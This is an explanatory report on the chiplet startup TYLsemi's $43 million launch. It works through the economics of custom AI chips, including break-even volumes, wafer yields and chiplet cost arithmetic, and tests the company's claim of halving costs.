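# TYLsemi's $43 million launch and the making of custom AI chips from ready-made parts

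## What TYLsemi announced in July 2026

TYLsemi (pronounced "tile semi") is a chip startup in San Jose, California. On 14 July 2026 it launched publicly, after a period of working without publicity, and announced that it had closed a $43 million early-stage funding round. According to the press release from TYLsemi (2026), Matter Venture Partners led the round, and Viola Ventures, GHOVC, Egis Technology and unnamed strategic investors joined it. TYLsemi plans to sell chiplets, small ready-made pieces of silicon that handle an AI processor's connectivity, power delivery and memory access. It also offers to build a customer's whole processor by turning the customer's own computing design into silicon, packaging that silicon with TYLsemi's chiplets, and managing the factories that make it all.

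Custom AI chips, or XPUs, are processors that a company has made for its own AI workloads. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known examples. SiliconANGLE's *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding* (2026) estimates that designing and building one has always cost hundreds of millions of dollars. TYLsemi says it can cut development cost and time by up to half. It also pitches its chiplets as a way to avoid depending on one supplier. Broadcom and Marvell, two large firms that design custom chips for others, have proprietary technology for fast links between chips. A company can get that technology only by hiring its owner to develop a chip, Stephen Nellis of Reuters explained in *TYLSemi raises $43 million to create building blocks of custom AI chips*. TYLsemi says its own chiplets will follow open standards, so that customers can combine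 them with parts from other suppliers.

### The investors, and what the company kept to itself

Of the named investors, Egis Technology has the closest connection to the product. The Taiwan-listed group reported in *乾瞻科技發表3奈米UCIe技術 加速推動Chiplet生態系創新* (2025) that one of its subsidiaries designs circuits for the links between dies in a package. A second subsidiary has shown Mobius 100, a processor platform built around Arm's designs. In TYLsemi's press release, Egis chairman Steve Lo called the startup's chiplets "highly complementary" to the group's plans and looked forward to "exploring opportunities" to use them. Egis could therefore become a customer as well as a shareholder, though Lo did not commit to an order.

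TYLsemi disclosed no valuation. Neither its press release nor the Reuters report gives one, and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the company on the deal, confirmed only that the $43 million round had closed and was oversubscribed (investors offered more than the company took). There is also no breakdown of how much each investor contributed, and the strategic investors are identified only as "leading companies across the global semiconductor and AI infrastructure ecosystem".

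TYLsemi does not name its customers either. The press release refers to "Tier-1 customer engagements", and an engagement can be anything from a technical discussion to a signed contract. In *SoC Interconnect and Fabric RTL Designer*, a job advertisement for its San Jose and Bangalore offices, TYLsemi says it has "paying customers", then a few paragraphs later cites letters of intent and "a clear path to revenue" as evidence of traction. These statements could both be true if, say, a customer is already paying for early design work. But a letter of intent usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy, and a company with substantial sales probably wouldn't say it has a path to revenue.

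### The founders and the sale of Alphawave

Mohit Gupta, the chief executive, and Sunil Bhardwaj both came from Alphawave Semi, a company based in London and Toronto. Alphawave worked in high-speed wired connectivity, licensing circuit designs, selling chiplets and designing custom chips for other firms, according to ITPro's *Qualcomm completes $2.4 billion Alphawave Semi acquisition*. The press release also lists SiFive, Cadence and Rambus among the founders' former employers, but doesn't specify which founder worked where.

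Gupta's career began in engineering at STMicroelectronics and Infineon, according to *Mohit Gupta*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org. Gupta then moved to the commercial side, including product marketing for memory and interfaces at Rambus from 2016 to 2018. Gupta joined SiFive, a designer of processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set, in 2019 and ran its custom-chip unit, OpenFive, from January 2021. Alphawave bought OpenFive for $210 million, according to eeNews Europe's *Alphawave completes its RISC-V, chiplet acquisition of OpenFive*. Alphawave IP (2022), as the buyer was then called, announced completion on 1 September 2022. Gupta moved with the unit and became general manager for custom silicon and for IP, which means circuit designs that one company licenses to another. Alphawave Semi's biography of Gupta confirms this career path.

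Bhardwaj has spent more time on getting chips manufactured. The Org's *Sunil Bhardwaj* lists jobs at Cypress Semiconductor from 2001 and Rambus from 2010. The Rambus jobs included managing its foundries (the factories that make chips for other companies) and later its operations. The profile then lists Cadence, which sells chip-design software and licensed circuits, from 2019, and Alphawave from 2022, as vice president of operations for custom silicon. Cadence is therefore on the company's list because Bhardwaj worked there. The two founders' dates at Rambus appear to overlap, which would mean they were colleagues before Alphawave.

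TYLsemi's plan looks much like the business they left. *Alphawave Semi, Custom Silicon*, a partner page on the website of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, lists custom chip design, packaging, and chiplets for I/O (input and output, the circuits that move data on and off a chip), memory and computing. While still at Alphawave, Gupta described the same approach on an Arm podcast, *The Chiplet Revolution Will Be Standardized*, arguing that startups should spend their effort on what sets them apart and buy the generic parts as "foundational chiplets". TYLsemi now calls its own products foundation chiplets. Gupta also recalled writing about I/O chiplets in 2017, perhaps a little early, and guessed that in about three years there would be a marketplace where anyone could buy ready-to-combine chiplets. The podcast is undated, but Gupta said the OpenFive deal was about two years earlier, which puts the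 conversation around 2024 and the predicted marketplace around 2027.

Qualcomm (2025) agreed to buy Alphawave, the founders' former employer, for about $2.4 billion on 9 June 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Qualcomm acquires chip designer Alphawave for $2.4B*, 2025). It expected to complete the purchase in the first quarter of 2026 but did so on 18 December 2025 (Converge Digest, *Qualcomm Completes Alphawave Semi Acquisition, Accelerates Data Center Push*, 2025). Some coverage of TYLsemi's launch, including SiliconANGLE's, says Qualcomm bought Alphawave "last summer", which is when the deal was agreed, not completed. TYLsemi announced its launch about seven months after completion. When the purchase was complete, Qualcomm (2025) put Alphawave's chief executive, Tony Pialis, in charge of its data-centre business. Qualcomm also acquired Alphawave's chiplets and circuit designs, so although the founders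 bring experience and contacts from Alphawave, TYLsemi has to develop or license its own circuits.

### An AI chip and its parts

An AI accelerator is a processor that trains and runs AI models in a data centre. It is a flat package on a circuit board. Most of the silicon inside does arithmetic, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), which is the bulk of the work in a neural network. Stacks of memory sit close by and feed it data. Other circuits, usually along the edges, exchange data with the rest of the server and with other accelerators. All of these parts need electricity at a low, steady voltage, and together they use a lot of it. In an interview with Electronics For You for *Power, Not Compute, Could Shape AI's Next Leap*, Gupta assumed that one accelerator draws roughly 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle.

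The silicon starts as a wafer, a thin disc on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. The factory then saws the wafer into rectangles called dies. If the accelerator's arithmetic, data links and other functions are all on one die, it is a monolithic chip. This is the simplest arrangement to understand, and for decades chipmakers moved towards it by putting more functions on a single die.

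Lithography machines limit how large a single die can be. They project the circuit pattern onto the wafer one rectangle at a time, and on the machines in standard use that rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after the reticle, the plate that carries the pattern. Many AI accelerators already come close to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding*, which includes an interview with Gupta. A designer who wants more silicon than that has to spread it over several dies.

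A chiplet is a die that does one part of the accelerator's work and shares a package with other dies. Our accelerator might have one large die for the arithmetic and a few small ones for the data links. One reason to split it up is to get past the reticle limit. *Taking Chiplets to the Next Level* (2026), a sponsored guide from Electronic Design, gives that reason along with another, which is that the dies can use different transistor technologies. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as 3nm or 2nm, though the names no longer measure any particular feature on the chip. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and cost more per wafer. Arithmetic circuits benefit from newer nodes much more than data links do, so on a monolithic chip the designer pays the newest node's price for circuits that gain little from it. With chiplets, the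 arithmetic can move to 2nm while the links stay on 3nm.

Making several dies behave like one chip takes advanced packaging, which mounts the dies very close together with much denser wiring between them than a circuit board allows. Broadcom has announced a package with more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon and up to 12 memory stacks, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #chiplets*. That much silicon is about seven times the area of the largest die a standard machine can print. Dies from different companies also need a common way to exchange data, and TYLsemi has chosen the open standard UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express).

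Engineers first describe what the accelerator's logic should do in a kind of code called RTL (register-transfer level). Other engineers then use a great deal of software to turn the RTL into a physical layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. Tape-out is when the finished layout goes to the factory. Fixing a mistake after tape-out can require new reticles and a wait of months for new wafers, so design teams check heavily beforehand. The first working chips go out as samples for testing before volume production.

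### Four products and one headline claim

The company announced three families of chiplets and one service:

- TYL.IO: chiplets that connect a processor to the rest of its server and to other AI chips in the rack, with optical links planned for later.
- TYL.Power: a voltage regulator inside the package, which converts incoming power to the low voltage the processor uses.
- TYL.Mem: planned chiplets for connecting memory, with no specifications so far.
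- TYL.Forge: the service that builds a complete custom chip around a customer's computing design.

The promised saving varies with who is reporting it.

| Source | Cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TYLsemi, press release | "up to 50%" lower | "up to 50%" lower |
| SiliconANGLE | lower by "almost 50%", and later in the article "50%+" | "less than half the time" |
| Tom's Hardware | up to 50% lower; 57% lower in one illustration | up to 50% lower |

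"Up to 50%" is a maximum, so a project that saves 10% would satisfy it, whereas "50%+" is a minimum. Finishing in less than half the time means saving more than half, which TYLsemi did not promise in its release. SiliconANGLE was partly paraphrasing Gupta, so the stronger versions may partly reflect loose wording on either side, and it seems fairest to hold the company to the release.

The 57% is TYLsemi's estimate of the fall in total cost for 100,000 devices, from $350 million to $150 million, including both chip development and the price of the chips. The company calls these figures illustrative. Later sections test the cost and time claims separately because the evidence for each is different.

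TYLsemi describes the portfolio as "production-ready" in its press release, but says that qualified customers will get samples of TYL.IO and TYL.Power in 2027, through a partnership with TSMC. Gupta, speaking to Tom's Hardware, expected samples of the first I/O chiplet in the second half of that year. TYLsemi hopes that processors it designs for customers will reach the market in 2029 or 2030.

### A customer to follow

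Gupta told Tom's Hardware that TYL.Forge is meant for customers such as a company that is building a large accelerator and brings its own matrix-multiplication engine. From here on, this report uses an invented company of this kind as its example. The company's engineers have designed an engine that suits its AI models better than anything on sale, and they have it working as RTL. The company needs 100,000 chips, the same volume as in TYLsemi's cost illustration.

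It lacks nearly everything else. It has no circuits for connecting the engine to a server or to other accelerators, no way to deliver power inside the package, nobody who has taken a large chip through tape-out, and no relationship with TSMC or a packaging company. It could hire people and build all this itself, pay an established design firm such as Broadcom or Marvell, or go to TYLsemi. It could also drop the project and buy existing accelerators.

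## Deciding whether to have a custom chip made, and by whom

The least risky option for our customer is to buy accelerators that are already on sale. Wheatley reported in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) that Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, adapted for AI) still run most AI workloads. They have a known price and plenty of software, and many engineers know how to program them. A custom chip costs a great deal to develop before the first one works, but each chip can then cost less than a GPU, partly because the customer doesn't pay for circuits its models never use. Whether the switch is worth it depends mainly on how many chips the customer needs.

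### The break-even volume

Suppose a GPU costs P, a custom chip that does the same work costs C, and the fixed cost of developing the custom chip is F. Then N GPUs cost P × N, and N custom chips cost F + C × N. The two totals are equal when

N = F ÷ (P − C)

The break-even volume is the fixed cost divided by the saving per chip. If the fixed cost is $100 million and the saving is $5,000 per chip, both invented figures, the break-even volume is 20,000 chips. Our customer needs 100,000, so it would save $500 million on the chips and be $400 million ahead after the fixed cost. A company that needed only 10,000 would lose $50 million.

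A company has to calculate the saving from custom chips for the same amount of work. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and a custom chip $20,000 (both invented prices), but replacing one GPU takes 1.25 custom chips. The replacement costs $25,000, so the saving is $5,000 instead of $10,000. A chip that draws a fifth less power than a 3-kilowatt accelerator also saves about 5,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year if it runs all the time. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $420 a year, or $2,100 over five years.

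Public estimates of the fixed cost are rough. *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026) put the cost of designing a chip at "hundreds of millions of dollars", without specifying a process node. TYLsemi's example implies a much lower cost for a 3nm-class chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the company assumed a price of $3,000 for each monolithic chip, so 100,000 chips account for $300 million of the $350 million total, leaving $50 million for everything else. Neither figure covers 2nm, which would presumably cost more.

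| Fixed cost | Break-even if each chip saves $2,000 | If it saves $5,000 | If it saves $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 25,000 chips | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| $100 million | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| $300 million | 150,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| $500 million | 250,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The fixed cost is uncertain enough to change the decision. With a saving of $5,000 per chip, our customer gains a lot if the fixed cost is $50 million and nothing if it is $500 million.

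If TYLsemi can halve the fixed cost of a custom chip, as it claims, the break-even volume would also halve. With a starting fixed cost of $300 million and a saving of $5,000 per chip, it would fall from 60,000 chips to 30,000. A company that buys a million chips would commission its own in either case. The lower cost would make the most difference to companies that buy between 30,000 and 60,000 chips, which is roughly the group TYLsemi hopes to serve.

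### Software and changing workloads

Software can add a lot to the fixed cost. Nvidia's customers get CUDA, its programming platform, and years of code that others have written for it. A new chip needs its own compiler, which translates a model's code into instructions for the chip, and its own library of fast routines. Suppose our customer employs 100 software engineers for three years at $400,000 a year each. That adds $120 million. In the example with a $100 million fixed cost, the break-even volume rises from 20,000 chips to 44,000. TYL.Forge doesn't remove this expense, since TYLsemi expects its customers to concentrate on their computing design, software and overall system.

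Tom's Hardware reported that custom chips currently take two, three or more years to develop. Both AI models and GPUs can change a great deal in that time. An engine built around the operations that today's models use most may be a poor fit for the models of 2029. Even if it still fits, the company has to compare its chip with the GPUs on sale then, which will probably do more work per dollar than today's.

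A custom chip can lose its performance lead within one GPU generation. Broadcom helped develop OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeno. On an earnings call, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the chip outperformed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). But he claimed only that Jalapeno was "comparable" to Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, on OpenAI's workloads. Tan was selling the product, so the true comparison may be less flattering.

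A simple way to allow for this is to estimate the probability, q, that the chip will still be worth deploying when it arrives. The company pays the fixed cost, F, either way but gets the saving only with probability q, so the break-even volume becomes F ÷ (q × saving per chip). If q is 50%, the break-even volume rises from 20,000 chips to 40,000. This assumes the company finds out whether the chip is worth deploying before it orders the production chips. If the chip isn't worth deploying and the company has already committed to buying them, it loses more.

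The largest buyers deal with the problem by designing one generation after another. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI is preparing to tape out a second Jalapeno and is already working on ideas for a third. But each generation adds another fixed cost, and our customer may be able to afford only one.

### Full-service partners

If our customer goes ahead, it can hire a firm to do most of the work between its RTL and finished chips. Broadcom has by far the biggest business of this kind. Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter ending 2 August 2026. AI chips brought in $16.7 billion of that, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Tan said custom accelerators made up 73% of AI revenue, which works out at about $12.2 billion. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the next quarter and will publish that quarter's results on 9 December.

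Tan told analysts that Broadcom had six core customers for AI chips, according to MarketBeat, and named Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google has a long-term agreement covering several generations of its TPU. Anthropic's agreements are for computing on those TPUs, so it counts as a customer without a Broadcom chip of its own design. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeno, and Broadcom expected to begin production shipments of Meta's accelerator in the autumn quarter.

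Marvell is much smaller. Its revenue for the quarter ending 31 October 2026 was $3.16 billion, up 52% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026). Data-centre revenue rose 75%, according to *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Hsiao's *Marvell revenue climbs 37% to a record US$2.74 billion* (2026) put data-centre revenue in the previous quarter at $2.17 billion, or 79% of the total. Data-centre revenue overstates the custom-chip business because it also includes connectivity products.

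Google is also a Marvell customer. The two companies have expanded their custom-chip deal to include a warrant (a right to buy shares) for up to 7% of Marvell's stock, depending on revenue milestones, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell Technology Q2 2027* (2026). Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, expected "a significant acceleration in our Custom business" from the second half of the financial year, which began in August (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell CEO pins custom silicon acceleration to second half of fiscal 2027*, 2026).

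Asia also has design houses. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, takes on custom AI chips. Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC), also Taiwanese, specialise in turning other companies' designs into layouts and managing production. TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder. These firms are probably the closest alternative to TYL.Forge for a customer that has RTL and little else.

Even with a full-service partner, the customer has to write the software and know what it wants the chip to compute. Broadcom also doesn't supply memory to its customers, and Tan said memory shortages could delay them in putting finished chips to use. The partner takes a profit too, so a company that leaves Nvidia still pays a supplier's margin. Broadcom's gross margin was 69% in its latest quarter, although that average includes its software business, and custom accelerators have lower margins than its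 other products.

### Licensed designs and AI design tools

Oxmiq, founded by the chip architect Raja Koduri, licenses a design that other companies can build into their own chips, much as Arm licenses processor cores. It has raised $60 million, including $35 million in its latest round (Dina, 2026, *Raja Koduri's Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*). The design, OxCore, combines a CUDA-compatible GPU engine, an engine for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and a third engine that coordinates the work. CUDA compatibility could save a licensee some of the software expense described above, but the licensee still has to find someone to lay out the chip, package it and manage the factories. Our customer needs help with those tasks and already has an engine it prefers, so it wouldn't need most of what Oxmiq sells.

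Other startups use AI to do the design work. *Cognichip Raises $60M Series A to Design Semiconductors With AI* (Bowden, 2026) reports that Cognichip has raised $93 million, including $60 million in April 2026, and that more than 30 companies use its technology. Its product assists chip engineers, so a company without any would have to hire some first. Architect Labs, which came out of stealth in June 2026 with $24 million, has a more ambitious plan to build an AI system that designs and verifies a whole custom chip. A customer would bring a workload and get back the silicon to run it, an arrangement the company calls "designless". The customer would still need a factory and a packaging company.

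These tools could become a problem for TYLsemi. Customers pay for ready-made chiplets partly because designing the same circuits again is slow and expensive. If AI makes that work cheap, reuse will save them less. Chiplets that have already worked in silicon would still have an advantage, since a design that passes every software check can fail once it is manufactured. TYLsemi doesn't have that advantage yet, because its first samples are due in 2027.

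### What TYLsemi would do for the customer

A company can buy just the chiplets from TYLsemi and package them with its own compute die, or it can bring an architecture, RTL or a finished die to TYL.Forge. Gupta expects many companies that buy just the chiplets to ask for help with packaging and testing too, because combining dies from several sources and managing the suppliers is difficult.

TYLsemi won't invent the customer's core computing architecture, which suits our customer because it already has its own. The customer would keep its computing engine and software team, and TYLsemi would supply nearly everything it lacks. But the customer would then depend on a startup for both its parts and its production schedule. It would depend on Broadcom or Marvell in a similar way, but they have shipped custom chips in volume and TYLsemi hasn't.

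### Whether large suppliers neglect smaller buyers

Gupta told Tom's Hardware that many of the larger custom-chip firms focus on a few customers, each worth billions of dollars a year. TYLsemi sees an opening among emerging AI companies and makers of computer systems, which are too small to interest those firms.

Broadcom has little reason to move engineers or packaging capacity to a small, one-off project. At $3,000 per chip, the price in TYLsemi's monolithic illustration, our customer's whole order would be worth $300 million. Going by its accounts, Broadcom takes in that much from custom accelerators in a little over two days. Supply is also tight. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Tan said Broadcom had secured enough to reach about $115 billion of AI revenue in its 2027 financial year and that demand exceeded even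 this.

Broadcom also helps its largest customers raise money. It has worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, and closed a first instalment of $35 billion for Anthropic in June. Our customer is unlikely to get similar help from Broadcom, and TYLsemi, a startup with $43 million, can't offer it.

The argument seems right about Broadcom but is weaker for other chip designers. Spread over a year, our customer's order would bring Marvell $75 million a quarter, or about 2.4% of its current revenue, which might be enough for Marvell to want it. Tom's Hardware counts dozens of contract chip designers that can develop custom processors of varying complexity, and the argument is unproven for them. Gupta also didn't name any buyer that Broadcom or Marvell had turned away, so the argument is based on incentives.

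Small companies sometimes get AI chips made. *The 10 Coolest Semiconductor Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Haranas, 2026) lists several that design their own and sell them to others, which gives our customer more standard products to choose from. d-Matrix has an accelerator called Corsair in full production. Etched, which builds chips for transformers (the type of neural network behind most large language models), has more than $1 billion in signed contracts. But Etched has raised $800 million, Axelera AI more than $450 million in equity, grants and debt, and Fractile $220 million in one round in May, and Fractile's chips may not be available until 2027. This money pays for staff, software and facilities as well as chip design. Still, a company that can't raise that much would benefit from a cheaper route, if TYLsemi can provide one.

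### Rival chiplet suppliers

Gupta also said there was "no pure-play chiplet company serving this market with a full portfolio". A pure-play chiplet company is one whose main business is chiplets, which excludes most of the obvious competitors.

The company most like TYLsemi is Alphawave, the founders' former employer, whose range of chiplets and services was at least as broad as the one TYLsemi has announced. Alphawave is now a division of Qualcomm, a large chipmaker, so it is no longer a pure-play company. A buyer might be more concerned that Qualcomm sells its own data-centre processors and could give them priority over outside customers.

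Astera Labs sells connectivity chips for AI servers and racks, so it competes for some of the same work as TYL.IO. Most of Astera's products are finished chips that sit outside the processor's package. Eliyan specialises in the links between dies, which is only one part of what TYLsemi plans to offer. Neither company has announced a range that covers connectivity, power and memory together.

Gupta's statement may therefore be accurate, but TYLsemi's first samples are still to come, so it doesn't meet the description yet either. It also sells a design service, so "pure-play" is a loose description. Tom's Hardware more modestly said that a few companies already offer custom design using standard chiplets and that TYLsemi hopes to join them. For our customer, the practical advantage would be getting several kinds of chiplet from one supplier that has tested them together, but the customer can't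 judge that until the chiplets exist.

### The $604 billion forecast

Gupta said the AI accelerator market was on track to reach $604 billion by 2033. Tom's Hardware quoted the figure without a source, so it is unclear who made the forecast or which products it covers. Other forecasts differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

Global Market Insights (2026) includes GPUs, custom chips and processors for devices outside data centres, but leaves out ordinary CPUs, standard memory, networking chips and complete servers. Business Market Insights' *AI Chip Market (2022-2033)* includes CPUs and covers industries from banking to cars. Grand View Research's *AI Accelerator Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* starts from a market of only $26 billion in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' *Narrative* (2025), which put GPU accelerators alone at $129 billion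 that year. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) raised the firm's forecast for 2030 by at least 75% within eight months.

| Forecaster | Starting point | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grand View Research | $26 billion in 2024 | $257 billion in 2033 |
| Business Market Insights | $200 billion in 2025 | $654 billion in 2033 |
| Global Market Insights | $210 billion in 2025 | $1.18 trillion in 2035 |
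| TechInsights, May 2025 | not given | $457 billion in 2030 |
| TechInsights, January 2026 | $220 billion in 2025 | over $800 billion in 2030 |

Nvidia's current sales and Broadcom's forecast suggest that the $604 billion figure may be too low. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, of which about $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). Four quarters at that level would bring in about $430 billion from data centres. Broadcom expects $230 billion of AI revenue in its 2028 financial year, which would bring the two companies' total to about $660 billion five years before Gupta's date. The comparison is approximate because both companies' figures include networking products, which a forecast for accelerators might leave out.

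The size of the whole market is a poor guide to TYLsemi's prospects. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, which designs its own processors and is unlikely to buy TYLsemi's chiplets. Custom chips are a smaller part of the market. According to a forecast covered in insideHPC's *Study* (2025), they will reach half of all accelerator shipments by 2029, but standard GPUs will still earn most of the revenue. Google and a few other very large buyers account for much of the spending on custom chips, often under multiyear agreements with Broadcom or Marvell.

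The percentages in this example are invented to show scale. Suppose custom chips take 30% of the $604 billion, or $181 billion, and smaller buyers account for 5% of that, or about $9 billion. If those buyers spend a fifth of their money on chiplets and design services, TYLsemi and its competitors would share a market of about $1.8 billion a year, or 0.3% of the $604 billion. That would still be plenty for a startup. TYLsemi could earn more by selling standalone chiplets to the largest buyers, and Gupta would consider customising them for a large strategic customer, provided the work didn't disrupt the standard products.

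Gupta described custom chips for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, as the fastest-growing segment of the market. Broadcom and Marvell already serve these customers. TYL.Forge is mainly for smaller companies like ours, and none of these forecasts includes an estimate of what such companies will spend.

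## Splitting the chip into dies, and the claim of half the cost

Once our customer decides to have a chip made, it has to choose between one large die and several smaller ones. TYLsemi's business depends on the smaller dies being cheaper. They could save the customer money in two ways, because small dies waste less silicon and ready-made ones spare the customer the expense of designing them. Anyone can check the first saving with arithmetic. The second depends on how many customers share the same ready-made dies.

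### Why large dies cost more

A factory charges by the wafer, so the cost of a die depends on how many working ones come out of each wafer. TSMC's wafers are 300 mm across. Rectangles don't fill a circle, and the incomplete dies around the edge are useless. Engineers often estimate the number of complete dies with this formula:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the edge. A wafer holds about 76 dies of 700 mm² or 640 dies of 100 mm².

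Some of those dies won't work. A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin the die it lands on, and a large die is more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is in square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per cm², about 90% of 100 mm² dies, 61% of 500 mm² dies and 50% of 700 mm² dies work.

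The cost of a working die is the wafer price divided by the number of working dies. At $30,000 per wafer, a 500 mm² die costs $443 and a 700 mm² die costs $797. The larger die has 40% more area and costs 80% more.

These formulas are crude, but they come close to a more careful estimate for a real product. In *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the chip's two dies, each about 800 mm², cost $900 together. It assumed a $17,000 wafer and a central yield of 60%. With the same inputs, the formula for dies per wafer gives $437 per working die, or about $875 for the pair.

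Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies defect-free than random scatter would. *CATCH*, an open-source cost model for chiplets (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), accounts for this with a different formula, yield = (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With an assumed α of 3, the yield of the 700 mm² die rises from 50% to 53%. The simple formula therefore slightly overstates the benefit of splitting a chip.

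Large dies also take more engineering. Gupta told Tom's Hardware that good yield becomes increasingly difficult to achieve once a die reaches 500 to 600 mm². Getting every signal to arrive on time is also hard on a die near the reticle limit. Gupta had worked on one such accelerator and found that the final 1% of this timing work could take disproportionate effort.

### Why data links can stay on an older node

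Arithmetic circuits gain more from newer process nodes than data links, the circuits that send data off the die, because arithmetic circuits are mostly transistors, which shrink. Data links also contain analog parts such as capacitors and inductors, which shrink much less, and they have to drive a strong, clean signal through a wire or metal bump whose size doesn't depend on the node.

imec's *Monolithic integration and chiplet architectures in current ASIC design*, an article from the Belgian chip research centre, says that analog circuits typically perform well on mature nodes. Keeping them there also lets a company reuse a design that already works, where a move to a newer node would mean designing and testing the circuits again. AMD is dividing its MI400 accelerator along these lines. Its compute dies are moving to TSMC's 2nm node while other dies in the package stay on 3nm, according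 to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*.

Taking the I/O circuits off the large die saves more than making them on an older node. Shrinking that die from 700 to 500 mm² saves $354, because a smaller die is less likely to have a defect and more copies fit on the wafer. Four 100 mm² I/O chiplets cost about $138 on a $20,000 wafer and $207 on a $30,000 wafer, so the older node saves $69 per package.

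### TYLsemi's illustration

TYLsemi's example compares two ways of making 100,000 devices. Tom's Hardware reported the designs, unit prices and totals. The two middle rows of costs below are calculated from those figures by multiplication and subtraction.

| | Single die | Chiplet version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon | one 700 mm² die, 3nm-class | one 500 mm² compute die, 3nm-class, and four 100 mm² I/O chiplets, one node older |
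| Unit price | $3,000 | about $600 |
| 100,000 units | $300 million | $60 million |
| All other costs | $50 million | $90 million |
| Total | $350 million | $150 million |

TYLsemi said the saving came from higher yields, reusable I/O silicon, cheaper licences and engineering, and much lower silicon costs per unit. It calls the figures illustrative.

If the figures add up this way, the lower unit price saves $240 million, but other costs rise by $40 million, leaving a net saving of $200 million. In TYLsemi's own example, then, the costs that should include development rise by 80%, which is awkward because the company's main claim is that development costs fall by up to half.

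One possible explanation for the extra $40 million is that the $600 leaves out what the customer pays for the I/O chiplets. A charge of $100 for each of the 400,000 chiplets would add up to that amount. Tom's Hardware gives no breakdown, so this is only a guess.

### Testing the unit prices

Tom's Hardware puts the price of a leading-edge wafer at around $30,000. If the older node costs $20,000 per wafer and both nodes have 0.1 defects per cm², the single die costs about $800. The chiplet version costs about $580, made up of $443 for the compute die and $138 for the four I/O chiplets. It uses 900 mm² of silicon instead of 700 but is still 27% cheaper before packaging.

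A 27% saving is useful, but TYLsemi's unit prices differ by a factor of five. Worse yields can't explain the gap. Even if the I/O chiplets were free, there would have to be about 0.6 defects per cm² for a 700 mm² die to cost five times as much as a 500 mm² die. About 1% of the large dies would then work, or roughly one per wafer, and each working die would cost nearly $29,000.

The $3,000 price would require a defect rate of about 0.29 per cm². But at that rate, the silicon for the chiplet version would cost about $1,310, more than twice TYLsemi's figure.

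The $600 is close to the bare silicon cost of $580, but the $3,000 is nearly four times the $800 bare silicon cost. The most likely explanation seems to be that TYLsemi compared a selling price with a manufacturing cost. Custom chip suppliers charge well above cost, and Epoch AI estimates what Google pays for a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the production cost.

A $3,000 price on an $800 die implies a gross margin of about 73%. At the same margin, the chiplet version would sell for about $2,190. Adding TYLsemi's implied $90 million of other costs gives a total of $309 million, which is 12% less than $350 million instead of 57% less.

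If we instead left the margin out of both versions, the single-die chips would be cheaper for our customer, at $130 million compared with $148 million for the chiplet version.

### Better inputs, and the volume at which the answer changes

The $30,000 wafer is closer to a 2nm price than a 3nm one. TSMC was rumoured to be planning to charge that much for 2nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. For 3nm, Epoch AI uses a median of $20,000 and a range of $17,000 to $22,000. TrendForce (2025) relayed a figure of $25,000 to $27,000 from supply-chain sources.

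Prices have been rising since then. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported planned increases of up to 15% for 3nm in the second half of this year. For 2027, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported a base increase of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes, plus another 10% to 15% for customers who want more capacity than they originally ordered. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) put the increases across TSMC and other foundries at 10% to more than 20%. If 3nm prices rose by 15% and then by 10%, a wafer would cost between $25,000 and $34,000, depending on which starting price is correct. So $30,000 may be about right by the time our customer orders.

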